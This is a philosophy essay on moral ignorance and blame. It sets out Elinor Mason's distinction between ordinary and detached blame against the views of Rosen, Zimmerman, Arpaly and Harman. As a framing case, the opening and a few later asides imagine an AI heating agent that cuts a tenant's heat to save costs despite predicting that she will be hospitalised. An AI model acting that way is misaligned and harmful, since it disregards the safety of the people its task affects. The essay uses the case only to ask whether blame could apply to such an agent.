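# Ordinary and detached blame for moral ignorance, and whether either fits AI systems

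## Why is moral ignorance a puzzle for blame?

Moral ignorance is the state of someone who knows the relevant facts about an act but does not know that the act is wrong, or does not see why those facts matter. Philosophers disagree about whether it excuses. They have mostly discussed human cases, but a case can also involve an AI agent. Suppose a landlord lets an agent run the heating in an apartment block and instructs it to cut costs. The agent has access to the tenants' medical notes, and its log contains a correct prediction that a night without heat will probably put one elderly tenant in hospital. The agent turns the heat off anyway, because the prediction does not affect how it ranks its options. The tenant's daughter may want to blame the agent, and not only the landlord or the company that built it. Whether that makes sense depends on what kind of blame she has in mind.

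Elinor Mason (2015), in *Moral ignorance and blameworthiness*, distinguishes two kinds of blame. In ordinary blame, we demand that a wrongdoer who shares our basic moral understanding recognise the wrong. In detached blame, which Mason calls "objective blame", we condemn someone who lacks that understanding and expect no answer. All of Mason's cases are human beings, so comparing the heating agent with them goes beyond what she claims. Her distinction responds to a dispute about people who had the facts but gave them no weight, and it is hard to follow without knowing that dispute.

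### Not knowing the facts, and not knowing what matters

A person can do something wrong without being blameworthy, that is, without being a fitting target of blame. The standard excuse is ignorance of fact. In Mason's example, someone pulls a lever that works a puppy-killing device. If she had no way of knowing or suspecting what the lever did, she is not to blame for the dead puppies. If instead she knows what the lever does, and pulls it because she does not know that killing puppies is bad, few people would excuse her as readily. Yet in both cases she can truthfully say that she did not know she was doing anything wrong.

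Outside thought experiments, moral ignorance and factual ignorance tend to be hard to separate. Nomy Arpaly, in *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”*, points out that many supposed moral errors are really factual errors with moral consequences, such as the belief that hitting children does them good. Philosophers therefore construct cases in which the wrongdoer knows the facts.

One example is JoJo, a character Susan Wolf invented in 1987. He is the son of a dictator called Jo, who brought him up to accept and copy despotic rule. JoJo has become cruel and ruthless, and he has never questioned any of it.

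Robert Harris, a real person, murdered two people in cold blood and showed no remorse. Gary Watson, writing in the same year as Wolf, discussed the murders and Harris's horrendous childhood. Harris is an awkward example of moral ignorance because he claimed to know right from wrong. Mason includes him because Harris plainly lacked something, perhaps the ability to understand that moral reasons are reasons to act.

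In Gideon Rosen's version of the ancient slaveholder example (*Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, 1999), a Sumerian lord buys and sells people who have defaulted on a debt or been captured in battle. He works them without pay and splits up families when it suits him. He does not think slaves are a lesser sort of human being, and he knows that slavery is a misfortune for the slave, much as illness is. But it has never occurred to him, or to anyone around him, that owning people is wrong.

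### Blame only for a knowing wrong

Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that all blame must trace back to a moment when the wrongdoer knew better. Elizabeth Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, and the entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both reconstruct the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Someone who does wrong from ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
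2. Nobody chooses her beliefs directly. So she can be to blame for her ignorance only through something she did or neglected earlier, such as a question she did not ask or a warning she did not read.
3. That earlier lapse was either a knowing wrong or a further case of ignorance. If she did not realise that she ought to ask the question, step 1 applies again, this time to the lapse.
4. The chain can therefore end only in an act that she did while fully aware that she should not do it. If her past contains no such act, she is blameless.

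Such an act is called "clear-eyed akrasia", where akrasia means acting against one's own best judgment. Harman retells one of Rosen's examples, in which a surgeon orders type A blood for a patient with type B because she forgot to double-check the chart. She did not know the blood was wrong, so whether she is to blame depends on whether she is to blame for forgetting. But she was not thinking about the chart when she forgot it, so she was acting from ignorance then too. If she knew that she tended to forget charts and that she ought to ask someone to remind her, and didn't ask, she can be blamed for that knowing failure and for what followed from it. If no such failure led to the lapse, nobody is to blame.

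The surgeon was wrong about a fact. The argument is controversial because Rosen and Zimmerman apply it unchanged to people who are wrong about morality. According to Mason, Zimmerman's reason is that a person who acts in ignorance of an act's wrongness cannot also know that it is wrong, whereas a person who acts in anger can. If blame is a response to someone defying her own view of what is right, then it does not fit a person who acts from moral ignorance.

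Rosen concludes without much hesitation that the slaveholder is not to blame, though what he did was monstrous. He ignored no arguments against slavery, because nobody had made any. He may have been as careful and reflective as anyone could reasonably ask, and it would have taken a moral genius to see through a practice that everyone accepted. Rosen also thinks that an American father in 1952 is not to blame for saving for his sons' college education but not his daughters'. When the daughters later reproach him, he ought to apologise, and it would be unseemly to argue, but he does have a good defence.

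Rosen imagines a woman called Bonnie who elbows aside a parent with two small children on a rainy afternoon and takes their cab. She knows they had a right to it but doesn't care. Rosen redescribes her not caring as a mistake about how much other people's claims weigh, and a mistake is a kind of ignorance. He then adds that a virus had recently rewired her brain and removed her concern for others, and that she has since considered the arguments for morality in good faith and found them unconvincing. Her ignorance is not her fault, so on his view she is not to blame. He suggests that the causes of ordinary selfishness are like the virus in every relevant way. He concedes that he asserts this last step without arguing for it, and much depends on it. Bonnie is also the human case closest to the heating agent, although Rosen doesn't make this comparison, because both have all the facts but fail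 to give them the right weight. The training that produced the agent's rankings would correspond to the virus.

This argument leads to a broad scepticism about blame, which comes in two versions. According to *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zimmerman and Neil Levy think that fully conscious wrongdoing of the required kind is rare. Rosen argues that we cannot identify it, because a person who acts against her settled judgment looks, even to herself, much like someone who convinces herself at the last moment that she is doing nothing wrong. On either version, most everyday blame is unwarranted.

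Most philosophers take that as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. Michele Moody-Adams offered one response in 1994, before Rosen had published his version. She argued that people who profit from a bad practice often take care not to find out that it is bad, and that such ignorance is no excuse. Mason agrees, and gives the example of a chief executive who asks for the profits but does not want to hear how his staff got them. She calls this bleary-eyed akrasia, meaning that the executive does know at some level. This response justifies much of ordinary blame, but it does not cover a wrongdoer whose ignorance is entirely honest, which is how Rosen describes his slaveholder.

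### Blame for not caring

Arpaly and Harman instead hold that blame responds to quality of will, the regard or disregard for others that an action expresses. Harman adopts a formula from Arpaly's 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*: an action is blameworthy when it results from caring too little about what is morally significant. This means concern for the things that in fact matter, such as whether somebody suffers, rather than a wish to be moral. On this view, the slaveholder is blameworthy because he knows that he is enslaving a human being and is not moved by it, even if he believes slavery is permissible.

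Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, argues against the parallel between moral ignorance and ignorance of fact. In one case, Anne gives her sick husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, but it is poison. Anne is blameless, either because she did not know that she was poisoning him or because she did not know that she was doing something wrong. The first explanation is enough to account for the case, so the case gives us no reason to accept the second. Only the second would help excuse the slaveholder, because he knows what he is doing.

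This seems right, and it removes the most natural reason for treating the two kinds of ignorance alike, but it does not show that moral ignorance fails to excuse. Harman supports that claim with direct judgments about cases, such as a Mafia member who kills a shop owner for refusing to pay extortion money and sincerely believes that loyalty to his own people makes this right. She takes him to be clearly blameworthy. Someone who shares Rosen's view of the slaveholder can say that the Mafia member is blameless too, and there is then little to appeal to except how bad that sounds.

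Arpaly also argues from a case about praise. If moral ignorance works like factual ignorance, it should cancel credit as well as blame. Someone who gives another person vitamins, believing they are poison, earns no praise for the good that results. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being, even though he believes that helping him is wrong. If honest moral ignorance cancels blame, it should also cancel Huck's credit, but Arpaly thinks Huck plainly deserves esteem. The argument depends on that judgment. Zimmerman is willing to say that Huck is blameworthy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Paulina Sliwa denies he merits moral praise, because he does not do the right thing intentionally.

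Arpaly and Harman have not always agreed about false moral beliefs that the evidence supports. Arpaly's 2003 book has a boy called Solomon, who grows up in a remote farming community and never gets to discuss anything abstract with a woman or read a book by one. He concludes that women are worse at abstract thinking. Mason takes Arpaly's position there to be that a false moral belief excuses if it is rational on the evidence, because no ill will went into it. Harman goes further. Even if the evidence justifies a false moral belief, she holds, the believer is to blame both for holding it and for acting on it, and is simply unlucky to have become, in that respect, a bad person. (She doubts that there are such cases, since ordinary life gives most people plenty of evidence about right and wrong.)

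Arpaly closes much of this gap in her later chapter. She treats Solomon's belief as a factual one, which can excuse as long as it is an honest mistake, and she denies that purely moral ignorance ever excuses, however honest. She and Harman still disagree about how innocent such ignorance can be. Arpaly thinks some false moral beliefs are honest mistakes. For example, generations of people condemned masturbation because everyone had taught them to, and Kant condemned it too. Harman thinks a false moral belief that bears on one's conduct is itself a way of failing to care, unless it rests on an innocent mistake of fact. So she praises Huck for what he does but blames him for what he believes.

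### Strawson's two attitudes and Watson's two senses of responsibility

Both camps draw on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". David Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, reads Strawson as saying that we normally take a participant attitude to other people. What they do and how they regard us matter to us personally, so we resent them, thank them and forgive them. With some individuals, such as very young children, we instead take an objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or care for them. For Strawson, this attitude can include emotions such as fear, repulsion or pity, but not resentment. Arpaly and Harman take from him the idea that resentment responds to the quality of someone's will. Rosen recommends something like the objective attitude toward the Sumerian lord.

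Watson later distinguished two senses of "responsible". An act is attributable to someone when it reveals something good or bad about who they are. Accountability concerns what others may demand of the person or impose on them. Watson used this distinction to explain mixed feelings about Harris. Harris's childhood explains how he became vicious but doesn't show that he wasn't, so the murders remain attributable to him. But people who learn about his childhood become less willing to hold him fully accountable.

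The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement over moral ignorance comes down to this difference: Rosen's side is thinking of accountability, while Arpaly and Harman are thinking of attributability. That is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because Harman claims more than that morally ignorant people have bad characters. Her 2019 paper compares two men who campaign against same-sex marriage, a sincere believer and a hired operative who knows the work is wrong. She concludes that a gay man whom they harm may fittingly resent the believer more. Resentment belongs to the participant attitude, so if she is right, the believer is open to much more than a low opinion of his character.

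### Too many excuses, or too few distinctions

Mason thinks that Rosen and Zimmerman excuse too many people. Their view excuses the slaveholder and JoJo, and probably Harris. She feels some pull toward it, but offers a comparison to weaken that pull. Jake waits at a bus stop because he does not know that the drivers are on strike. We can easily say that we would have done the same as Jake. It is much harder to say that we would have whipped slaves and sold their children if we had been born into the slaveholder's class and century. Our discomfort with that thought suggests that we see the slaveholder's ignorance as a flaw in him rather than a gap in his information. But a follower of Rosen can reply that the thought is horrible because the acts are horrible, and nobody disputes that the acts were wrong. The comparison is therefore little more than suggestive.

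Mason agrees with much of the other side's view. Like Harman, she believes that people can be blameworthy without any fault in the way they formed their beliefs, but she objects to Harman's argument for this. As Mason reads Harman's 2011 paper, the slaveholder is to blame because he could have come to believe the truth. Mason replies that this shows at most that he failed to meet an obligation, which reveals nothing about his will. Harman has since rejected that reading and holds that the slaveholder's belief is objectionable in itself, as a way of not caring, whether or not he could have given it up.

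The remaining complaint is that this view treats different cases alike. If blameworthiness depends only on whether an act expresses the agent's own bad attitudes, then the slaveholder, JoJo and Harris are all fully blameworthy, and there is nothing more to say about any of them. Yet people hesitate to blame each of them, and Mason gives a different reason in each case: everybody around the slaveholder shared his ignorance, JoJo never had access to another way of seeing things, and Harris's emotional development was stunted. She wants an account that explains this hesitation.

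Arpaly offers a partial reply. It is hard to stay angry at people for doing what we fully expect them to do, and we expect ancient slaveholders to own slaves. We may be lenient because of how anger works, and then mistake our leniency for a sign that they deserve less blame. This explanation is plausible for the slaveholder but poor for Harris, whose crimes were not typical of his time or place and did not strike anyone as routine. His childhood seems to be what makes us lenient, but it is irrelevant if blame depends only on the quality of his will.

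Mason responds by distinguishing more than one kind of blame. She thinks Rosen and Zimmerman are roughly right about people who know at some level that they are doing wrong, and that ordinary blame applies to them. JoJo and Harris do not know this at any level, so she thinks only detached blame applies to them, and that the damage in their histories can weaken even that.

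## When is ordinary blame fitting?

In ordinary blame, as Mason understands it, we address someone who already had what she needed to do better. The tenant's daughter could blame the heating agent in this way only if it met Mason's conditions, which Mason wrote with human beings in mind. She developed them over about nine years, in the 2015 paper, a chapter from 2017, the book *Ways to be Blameworthy* and a set of replies to critics from 2024, and what she requires the wrongdoer to know changes along the way. The book has the fullest version. There Mason (2019) holds that the basic way to be blameworthy is to fail to try hard enough to do well by morality. Spelled out, a person is a fitting target of ordinary blame for an act if:

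1. she has a good enough grasp of Morality, which is Mason's name, with a capital M, for the broadly correct moral outlook that she takes to be roughly ours;
2. she failed to try, or did not try hard enough, to do well by Morality;
3. she knew at some level that she was failing (Mason's reflexivity requirement).

Mason calls such an act subjectively wrong, meaning that the agent acts wrongly by her own standards. But Flanders, reviewing *Ways to be Blameworthy*, points out that the account is not entirely subjective, because the agent's standards have to be roughly right. A lazy mafioso who forgets to collect the extortion money also falls short of his own standards, but nobody thinks he should feel remorse. Philosophers disagree about how much of Morality a person must grasp, and some think that ordinary blame requires no prior grasp at all.

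### Why Mason starts from trying

*Do the Right Thing* (Mason 2017) begins with a medical case that Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very likely relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Giving the curative drug would in fact be best, but it would be reckless for her to try. She should give drug A, even though she knows it is not the best option.

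Holly Smith built a parallel case against the reply that Jill should aim at whatever a reasonable person would do. An agent may know that a reasonable person would choose one of two options and that the other is terrible, without knowing which is which. If a third option is merely acceptable, she should take it. Mason concludes that we are morally required to try to do well by the things that make acts good or bad, balancing the values and risks as best we can, rather than to aim at "the right act" under either description.

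H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross proposed earlier that we should do whatever we believe to be morally best. Mason objects that, on this proposal, a person with horrendous moral beliefs acts rightly whenever he follows them. She avoids this result by restricting subjective rightness to people whose moral beliefs are already roughly right. Similarly, a baseball player who is unsure of the rules can still make better or worse decisions by the standards of baseball, but it makes no sense to judge someone by those standards if he is playing another game.

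Her other complaint is that a person's beliefs at a given moment may result from laziness or self-deception, and the beliefs themselves need not give the person any reason to check them. An investor who wants only to make money has no reason to look into how a company treats people, but the goal of acting morally would give her one. Trying to act morally therefore includes staying alert and being ready to re-examine one's beliefs and ask for advice. Mason compares it to trying to be a good parent. Parents rarely know in advance what good parenting will involve, so they watch how things go and change course.

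Trying to do well by morality doesn't require constant conscious effort. The chapter takes its title from Spike Lee's film, in which the police kill an unarmed Black man and Mookie, who delivers pizzas, throws a trash can through a window. Mason reads Mookie as trying to do well by morality, though he calculates nothing. But trying does require "having a goal that one knows one has", and the reflexivity requirement is based on this. Someone who has never heard of chess is not failing to try to win at it. Similarly, only a person who has at some point been aware of Morality as a goal can fail to try to do well by it.

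Björnsson and Bykvist (2020) explain in their review of *Ways to be Blameworthy* that this account has an unusual consequence for excuses. Ordinary excuses appeal to ignorance or lack of control. But we already judge how hard someone tried by what she did with the information and control she had, so a person who failed to try has no ordinary excuse. She can only point to circumstances that show she did less badly than it seemed. For someone in a deep depression, for example, just thinking that she ought to do something may count as trying, even if she doesn't do it.

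Björnsson and Bykvist also think Mason says too little about what trying is. She lets the agent's own assessment settle what counts as trying, within limits that she barely describes. She also writes that someone is trying if she does what she takes to be most likely to achieve her goal. A half-hearted person can meet that standard if she made little effort to work out what was likely to succeed. Björnsson and Bykvist suggest that a person tries to achieve an end when her concern for it governs what she does and trumps her other ends. That seems a better definition, but it is awkward for Mason to adopt because it explains trying by how much a person cares. Arpaly and Harman had already proposed to explain blameworthiness that way, without any reflexivity requirement.

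### What the wrongdoer has to know

Mason's standard example of an ordinary wrongdoer is Tony Blair, the British prime minister from 1997 to 2007. In the 2015 paper, she says that he did many wrong things in office, without listing them. On her account, he understood roughly what morality required, so he belongs to our moral community, but he was too easily swayed by the wrong sorts of reason and did not try hard enough. She finds it plausible that he knew, at some level, that what he was doing was wrong, and that much of his ignorance was motivated. She adds that if we learned he had been a lonely child who longed for an older brother to admire, we would understand some of his actions better but have no less reason to blame him.

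At this stage Mason's view is close to Rosen's and Zimmerman's. She drops their demand for full awareness but keeps the demand for knowledge, so bleary-eyed akrasia is enough for blame. We can say of people like the chief executive who does not want to hear where his profits come from that they should have known better. Mason thinks this claim has to refer to something that the agent "herself, as she is, did wrong". She thinks it is useless for settling blame if it means only that a reasonable person would have known, because we could then blame people for missing what is obvious to us but was never obvious to them.

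By the time of the book, the knowledge can be what Driver (2023), in *Understanding blame*, describes as background knowledge. The agent would have seen the right thing to do if she had tried harder or thought for longer, but she did not use what she knew. *Indifference as excuse* (2023) gives the example of Solomon, a philosophy professor who ignores the work of his female colleagues (a modern counterpart of Arpaly's farm boy). In one version, he knows that sexism exists and is bad, but he thinks of it as something abstract that does not happen in universities. He does not believe that he is doing anything wrong, so Rosen and Zimmerman would excuse him. Mason would not, because Solomon already holds values by which his behaviour is wrong.

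Mason (2024) goes further in *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits*, saying explicitly that ordinary blame can be apt even if the wrongdoer does not really know that the act is wrong, and even if her ignorance does not stem from an earlier culpable act. It depends on whether she could have reached a better answer from the basic starting points she accepts if she had tried harder. Laziness or bitterness may have stood in her way, but neither excuses her. Nor does it matter whether anyone else could persuade her. Mason is thinking of people like an "otherwise wonderful" aunt who is a bit homophobic, whose prejudice does not fit with the rest of what she believes. Unlike her, JoJo, the dictator's son, could not have come to see things correctly on his own, however hard he tried, though extensive education could bring him to do so.

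It is easy to miss how much this changes, because Blair comes out blameworthy every time. In the book, as Markovits reports in a commentary, Mason puts his conduct down to self-deception and suggests that he may have been promoting his own interests while thinly disguising this from himself. Markovits objects that this cannot be true of every politician whose actions we deplore, since some of them surely take themselves to be doing good. (Mason does not claim otherwise.)

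Suppose Blair was sincere. By the 2015 paper's standard, ordinary blame is then fitting only if he knew better at some level. By the 2024 standard, it is fitting even if he didn't, as long as principles he already accepted, about honesty or the value of human life, supported a better answer that he could have reached with more effort.

Mason's verdicts on sexism also seem to have changed. In 2015 she discussed Rosen's example of a father in 1952 who saved only for his sons' education. She blamed him in the ordinary way for whatever he knew deep down was wrong, but not for the mainstream sexism he believed in sincerely and without culpable error. In 2024 she wrote that most people with sexist views should know better. The father presumably loved his daughters and thought that talented children should have a chance to use their talents. If so, his own values supported a better view, and whether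 ordinary blame fits him depends on whether effort alone would have led him to it in 1952.

The 2024 test is more plausible than the earlier ones. We do blame people for prejudices they have never examined, without first establishing that they secretly knew better. But the test is hard to combine with the reflexivity requirement. Mason now lists blind spots, alongside laziness and self-deception, among the reasons people hold views they should have given up. A lazy thinker often has an inkling that she is being lazy, but a person with a real blind spot has no such inkling. Perhaps she knows only that she has the general goal of doing well by others, which is less than knowing that she is failing at it.

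Björnsson and Bykvist had proposed a simpler condition. They argue that blame can be revelatory, because someone may first realise how badly she responded to another person's needs when that person blames her. She must be able to recognise the failure once it has been pointed out, which requires a grasp of Morality, but she need not have known at the time that she was falling short. The 2024 test brings Mason close to this position, though she still requires that the agent could have recognised the failure by her own efforts. It also answers part of Markovits's complaint that the reflexivity requirement rules out ordinary blame for too many people whom we rightly blame.

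Relaxing the knowledge condition makes the problem of control worse. In Angela Smith's example, a person forgets a friend's birthday. Suppose she knows the date and the slightest prompt would have reminded her. By her own standards, she should have called. But nothing prompted her, and while her mind was on other things she could not use that knowledge in deciding what to do. Rosen, Zimmerman and Levy can therefore agree that she should have called, even in Mason's sense of "should", and still excuse her because she had no voluntary control over whether she did. If blame requires control, knowledge that stays in the background seems to be no better a basis for blame than ignorance.

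In her 2015 paper, Mason discusses one of Harman's cases, in which a parent forgets to collect a child from school. We expect parents with bad memories to set alarms, write notes and ask for help, and Mason thinks we probably would not blame a parent who had done all of that and still forgot. This suggests that blame depends on whether the person had been trying all along. On Mason's 2017 account, trying is a continuing commitment, so the friend's failure may lie in months of not bothering to keep a calendar rather than in the moment when she forgot the birthday.

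This moves the question of control to an earlier time, and Rosen's regress applies there too. Unless she once decided not to keep a calendar while aware that she should, Rosen will say that she did not control that lapse either. Mason cannot satisfy someone who insists that blame requires a conscious choice at some point. She has to deny that requirement, and the best reason to deny it is that it would leave so little ordinary blame fitting, which is also what turned most philosophers against Rosen.

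### Blame as a reminder

Mason argues that ordinary blame should depend on what the wrongdoer knows or could have worked out because such blame is a form of communication. She adapts this idea from Michael McKenna, who describes blame as a move in a conversation. The wrongdoer opens the conversation by acting with ill will or indifference, and the person who blames her replies. Mason adds that this reply contains a demand that the wrongdoer recognise what she did and accept the blame for it.

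We can demand this, Mason thinks, because we are not telling the wrongdoer anything new. In a passage that *Indifference as excuse* quotes from the book, she says that in blaming someone she is "acting as a proxy for her own conscience". The argument has two steps. To blame in the ordinary way is to remind a wrongdoer of values that she holds and did not live up to. Nobody can be reminded of values she does not hold, so people without a grasp of Morality are not fitting targets. (The 2024 test strains the metaphor a little, since the aunt has never drawn the conclusion that we are supposed to be reminding her of. We can still remind her of the premises.)

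In response to this argument, *Indifference as excuse* objects that whether blame is appropriate should not depend on how the wrongdoer will take it. Mason says that communicative blame is pointless when addressed to people who are not acting badly by their own standards. But suppose Solomon knows his conduct is wrong and hates being blamed so much that he would deny everything if confronted. Trying to get an acknowledgement from him is also pointless. If pointlessness excuses the people Mason describes, it should excuse Solomon too, and many others, since most people find it hard to admit fault.

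The objection works against some of Mason's wording, but she can answer it. "Expect" can mean predict or require, and a teacher can expect homework from a pupil in the second sense even when she is fairly sure he won't hand it in. Mason holds that the blamer is entitled to expect recognition because members of a moral community who want to remain in good standing have to accept blame when they have earned it. Solomon is still a member when he is in denial, and everything we would be reminding him of is true of him. He can still owe us an admission even if we have no hope of getting one.

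Driver doubts that blame is essentially communicative. Much blame, perhaps most, stays private, and sometimes the blamer wants nothing more to do with the wrongdoer. These cases don't count as detached blame either, because Mason reserves that for people outside the moral community, and the wrongdoer may fully understand morality. The objection is less damaging than it looks, because someone can make a demand in her own mind without wanting the wrongdoer to meet it. A woman whose brother has cheated her, for example, may never want to hear from him again and still think that he owes her an acknowledgement.

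Another of Driver's objections is harder to answer. Some failures are blameworthy although nobody was entitled to demand anything. A woman has the right to refuse to donate bone marrow, but we may blame her for refusing if her sister will die without it. Partners in a loving relationship expect each other to care about what the other wants, but it would be odd to demand this, because each of them should want to. Mason could reply that the demand comes after the failure and is only that the person recognize it. But she ties the demand to wrongdoing, and in Driver's cases nobody has done anything strictly wrong. Driver also considers whether the response is criticism instead of blame, and answers that anger, which is characteristic of blame, may be warranted in such cases.

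It is also unclear what the wrongdoer should recognise. On Mason's account, she should recognise that she failed to try. Björnsson and Bykvist observe that blame sometimes targets general moral laziness, but usually targets something more specific, such as a harm or risk to which the wrongdoer gave too little weight. They seem to be right. Someone whose friend left her alone in hospital wants him to see what that was like for her, and he could truthfully admit to making too little moral effort without seeing this.

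### Recognition without remorse

In the 2015 paper, Mason mentions in passing that ordinary blame implicitly demands amends. Her book describes a demand for a more inward response, and Björnsson and Bykvist find two versions of this demand there. When Mason introduces ordinary blame, she says it demands that the wrongdoer both recognise the wrong and feel remorse. A few pages later, she says the blamer expects only recognition and hopes for remorse.

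Mason's treatment of Scrooge fits the weaker version. She considers him as someone who can recognise that he has done wrong, even if his constitution ensures that morality will never move him. She counts him as a fitting target of ordinary blame because this capacity for recognition is enough. Björnsson and Bykvist suspect that this may be her considered view, but they do not see how she can derive it from the aims of communicative blame. People who blame each other typically want more than a cold admission. If Scrooge agrees that he treated his clerk badly and goes back to his accounts, the clerk has everything that Mason's weaker demand requires, but he will probably feel that Scrooge has not answered him.

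The weaker version also requires a fine distinction between Scrooge and Robert Harris. Mason holds that ordinary blame does not fit Harris because he did not grasp what morality required of him. Scrooge, then, must see that he has a reason to treat his clerk better and yet be wholly unmoved by it. This may be coherent, but it would be hard to tell from talking to either man whether it was true of him.

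If ordinary blame does demand remorse, Mason faces a different difficulty, because remorse is painful. A wrongdoer might accept that she fell short by her own standards and still ask why she ought to suffer for it, especially if what she knew was only in the background when she acted. Mason says in the book that she is explaining when blame is fitting, not claiming that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and she does not regard inflicting suffering as an essential part of blame. But a demand for remorse is a demand for something painful, whatever the blamer's purpose, so this reply does little to resolve the difficulty. Mason could instead adopt the weaker version, on which the blamer only hopes for remorse. The pain would then need much less justification, but she would have to settle for Scrooge's answer.

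Mason also appeals to the idea of good standing. To take a full part in the moral community, people have to accept blame and the remorse that goes with it. But this does not answer the wrongdoer's question, which was why membership should require pain. Mason makes a similar argument about a case with no subjective wrong. Perdita borrows a necklace of sentimental value from a friend and loses it. She was trying hard enough and simply forgot where she had put it, so she is not blameworthy in the ordinary sense. Mason thinks she should still take responsibility and let herself feel remorse, because friendship requires that kind of investment. But if the needs of a relationship can call for remorse from Perdita, who did not fail by her own lights, they cannot be what makes remorse the right response to such a failure. Driver does not think friendship calls for remorse even in Perdita's case.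 She says a good friend would tell Perdita that there was no need to apologise and let her pay for a pizza.

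## What is detached blame?

On Mason's account, ordinary blame does not fit JoJo, the dictator's son, because nobody can remind him of values he never held. But she thinks that some of the reactions people have when they hear what he has done are another kind of blame, which she called "objective blame" in 2015 and renamed "detached blame" in her 2019 book. The tenant's daughter may also come to blame the heating agent in this way if she stops hoping for an answer from it and simply condemns it, though Mason considers only human wrongdoers.

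### Condemning without asking for anything

Carlsson (2021), in *A Review of Elinor Mason’s Ways to be Blameworthy*, lists the forms that detached blame takes in the book: an emotion such as anger, disdain or repugnance, or a change in how we deal with the wrongdoer, such as avoiding him or expecting less of him. Each goes further than judging that someone is blameworthy. A historian can judge that a dead tyrant was blameworthy and feel nothing about it, but once she despises him, she is blaming him. "Detached" refers to our distance from the wrongdoer, as *Indifference as excuse* points out, so detached blame can still be furious.

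Detached blame leaves out the demand that the wrongdoer acknowledge what he did, feel remorse or make amends. Mason says this makes it less stringent than the blame we direct at our peers. It is more stringent in another way, because it usually involves complete alienation from the person. If an otherwise wonderful aunt says something homophobic at dinner, her family will argue with her, and she may apologise and be welcome again the following week. We do not argue with a dictator, and he has no obvious way to be welcomed back. Flanders, in his review of *Ways to be Blameworthy*, regrets that Mason hardly mentions forgiveness, and the omission is noticeable here. Ordinary blame can end when the wrongdoer apologises and the victim forgives him, but a detached blamer asks for nothing, so it is unclear what would end the blame other than the blamer losing interest.

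Mason thinks detached blame is worthwhile even if the wrongdoer will not listen, because we react more for one another's benefit than for his. As she writes in her book, quoted in *Indifference as excuse*, "We demonstrate to each other our commitment to our values." Avoiding the wrongdoer also gives him fewer chances to hurt us and makes it clear that we do not condone what he did. The avoidance can be partial. Colleagues might stop inviting a sexist professor to certain meetings but still be glad to have him as a neighbour.

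The wrongdoer may notice all this and behave better, but only because he dislikes being condemned. He has still been given no reason to think he was wrong.

Flanders infers that detached blame is more outward than ordinary blame. We can resent a friend in silence, but if the purpose of detached blame is to vent our feelings or reaffirm shared values, we have to express it. This makes it resemble punishment. But the inference assumes that this purpose is essential to detached blame, and Mason also says that we are bound to react when someone violates what we hold dear. Someone on a train who reads about a massacre and feels contempt for the general who ordered it seems to be blaming him, even though she has communicated nothing to anyone.

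Detached blame also makes mistakes hard to discover. We often do not know what a wrongdoer values, and *Indifference as excuse* notes that the simplest way to find out is to blame him in the ordinary way and listen to his answer. If he says "sorry, I know", we were right to address him. If he cheerfully confirms that he never reads women's work, we can revise our view of him. Someone who begins with detached blame does not wait for an answer and may never learn that the man would have apologised.

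### Kleinbart and the poison

Mason's 2015 paper presents detached blame as the middle stage of a retreat. Her main example comes from an opponent, Gideon Rosen, who in 2008 described a man called Kleinbart. At a dinner party, Kleinbart tells a funny story that reveals too much about his wife and upsets her. He doesn't notice, because he doesn't care very much about her. He knows that indifference can make a person insensitive, so he takes more trouble over her feelings than he otherwise would, and Rosen stipulates that he takes enough. He is not careless in starting or continuing the story, but he misses something that a loving husband would have seen.

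Rosen uses Kleinbart to challenge the view that blame responds to quality of will. Kleinbart's will is objectionable, but everything he does deliberately is good, and he did nothing to cause his lack of love. Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him, but admits he has no decisive argument.

Mason agrees that Kleinbart's wife cannot blame him in the ordinary way. He has done nothing deliberately bad, so there is no point in raising it with him. But she will not be indifferent either. She will blame him for what he is, a husband who does not love his wife. Mason then adds a further chapter, in which the wife learns that Kleinbart has been the victim of a slow poisoning that wore away his love. Her attitude changes again, from something close to dislike to something closer to pity. The retreat has three stages:

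1. In ordinary blame, we treat the wrongdoer as someone who knew better, at least at some level, and we expect an answer from him.
2. In detached blame, we give up on an answer but still regard him as the author of what he did.
3. In Strawson's objective attitude, we see him mainly as someone to whom things have happened, and we think about how to help, manage or avoid him.

Mason denies that the last step excuses Kleinbart. An excuse shows that someone we took to have ill will did not have it, whereas the poison shows that Kleinbart is less of an agent than we thought. She calls the change a further disengagement. His wife pities him partly because he has lost his standing as a person she can hold something against, so a proud man in his position might prefer to be blamed.

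Strawson did not describe the middle stage, but he allowed repulsion as part of the objective attitude. Mason argues that this repulsion is sometimes a response to a fault in the person, and can then reasonably be called blame. A flood or a virus can be bad for us, but an agent is bad because of his intentions, and he can have bad intentions without understanding morality.

Kleinbart illustrates the retreat well, but he is weak evidence that its middle stage is blame. His wife may be hurt, like him less, and leave him, and Rosen can accept all of this without agreeing that she blames him. We do not usually think people deserve condemnation for falling out of love. Kleinbart is also not a moral outsider, since he knows what he owes his wife and tries to provide it. Mason acknowledges that she is stretching the analogy when she says the couple do not share a community of values. JoJo is a better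 example for her, because contempt for a cruel ruler is much easier to recognise as blame than a wife's disappointment is.

### Which attitudes belong to the wrongdoer

If detached blame responds to what someone is like, it should not respond to attitudes that are not really theirs. In the 2015 paper, Mason requires that the attitude stem from the agent's evaluative judgements (views about what matters) and be at least loosely connected with them. If a hypnotist makes a kind man despise foreigners for an evening, this condition excludes his contempt because it does not reflect anything he values, and we have no reason to think badly of him. The condition also excludes a stray impulse unrelated to the rest of a person's outlook.

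An attitude can count as an agent's own even if the agent is unaware of it or cannot give reasons for it. Mason counts Robert Harris's homicidal tendencies as his own even if he could not have explained them. She excludes features like height and eye colour, for which nobody could give reasons even in principle.

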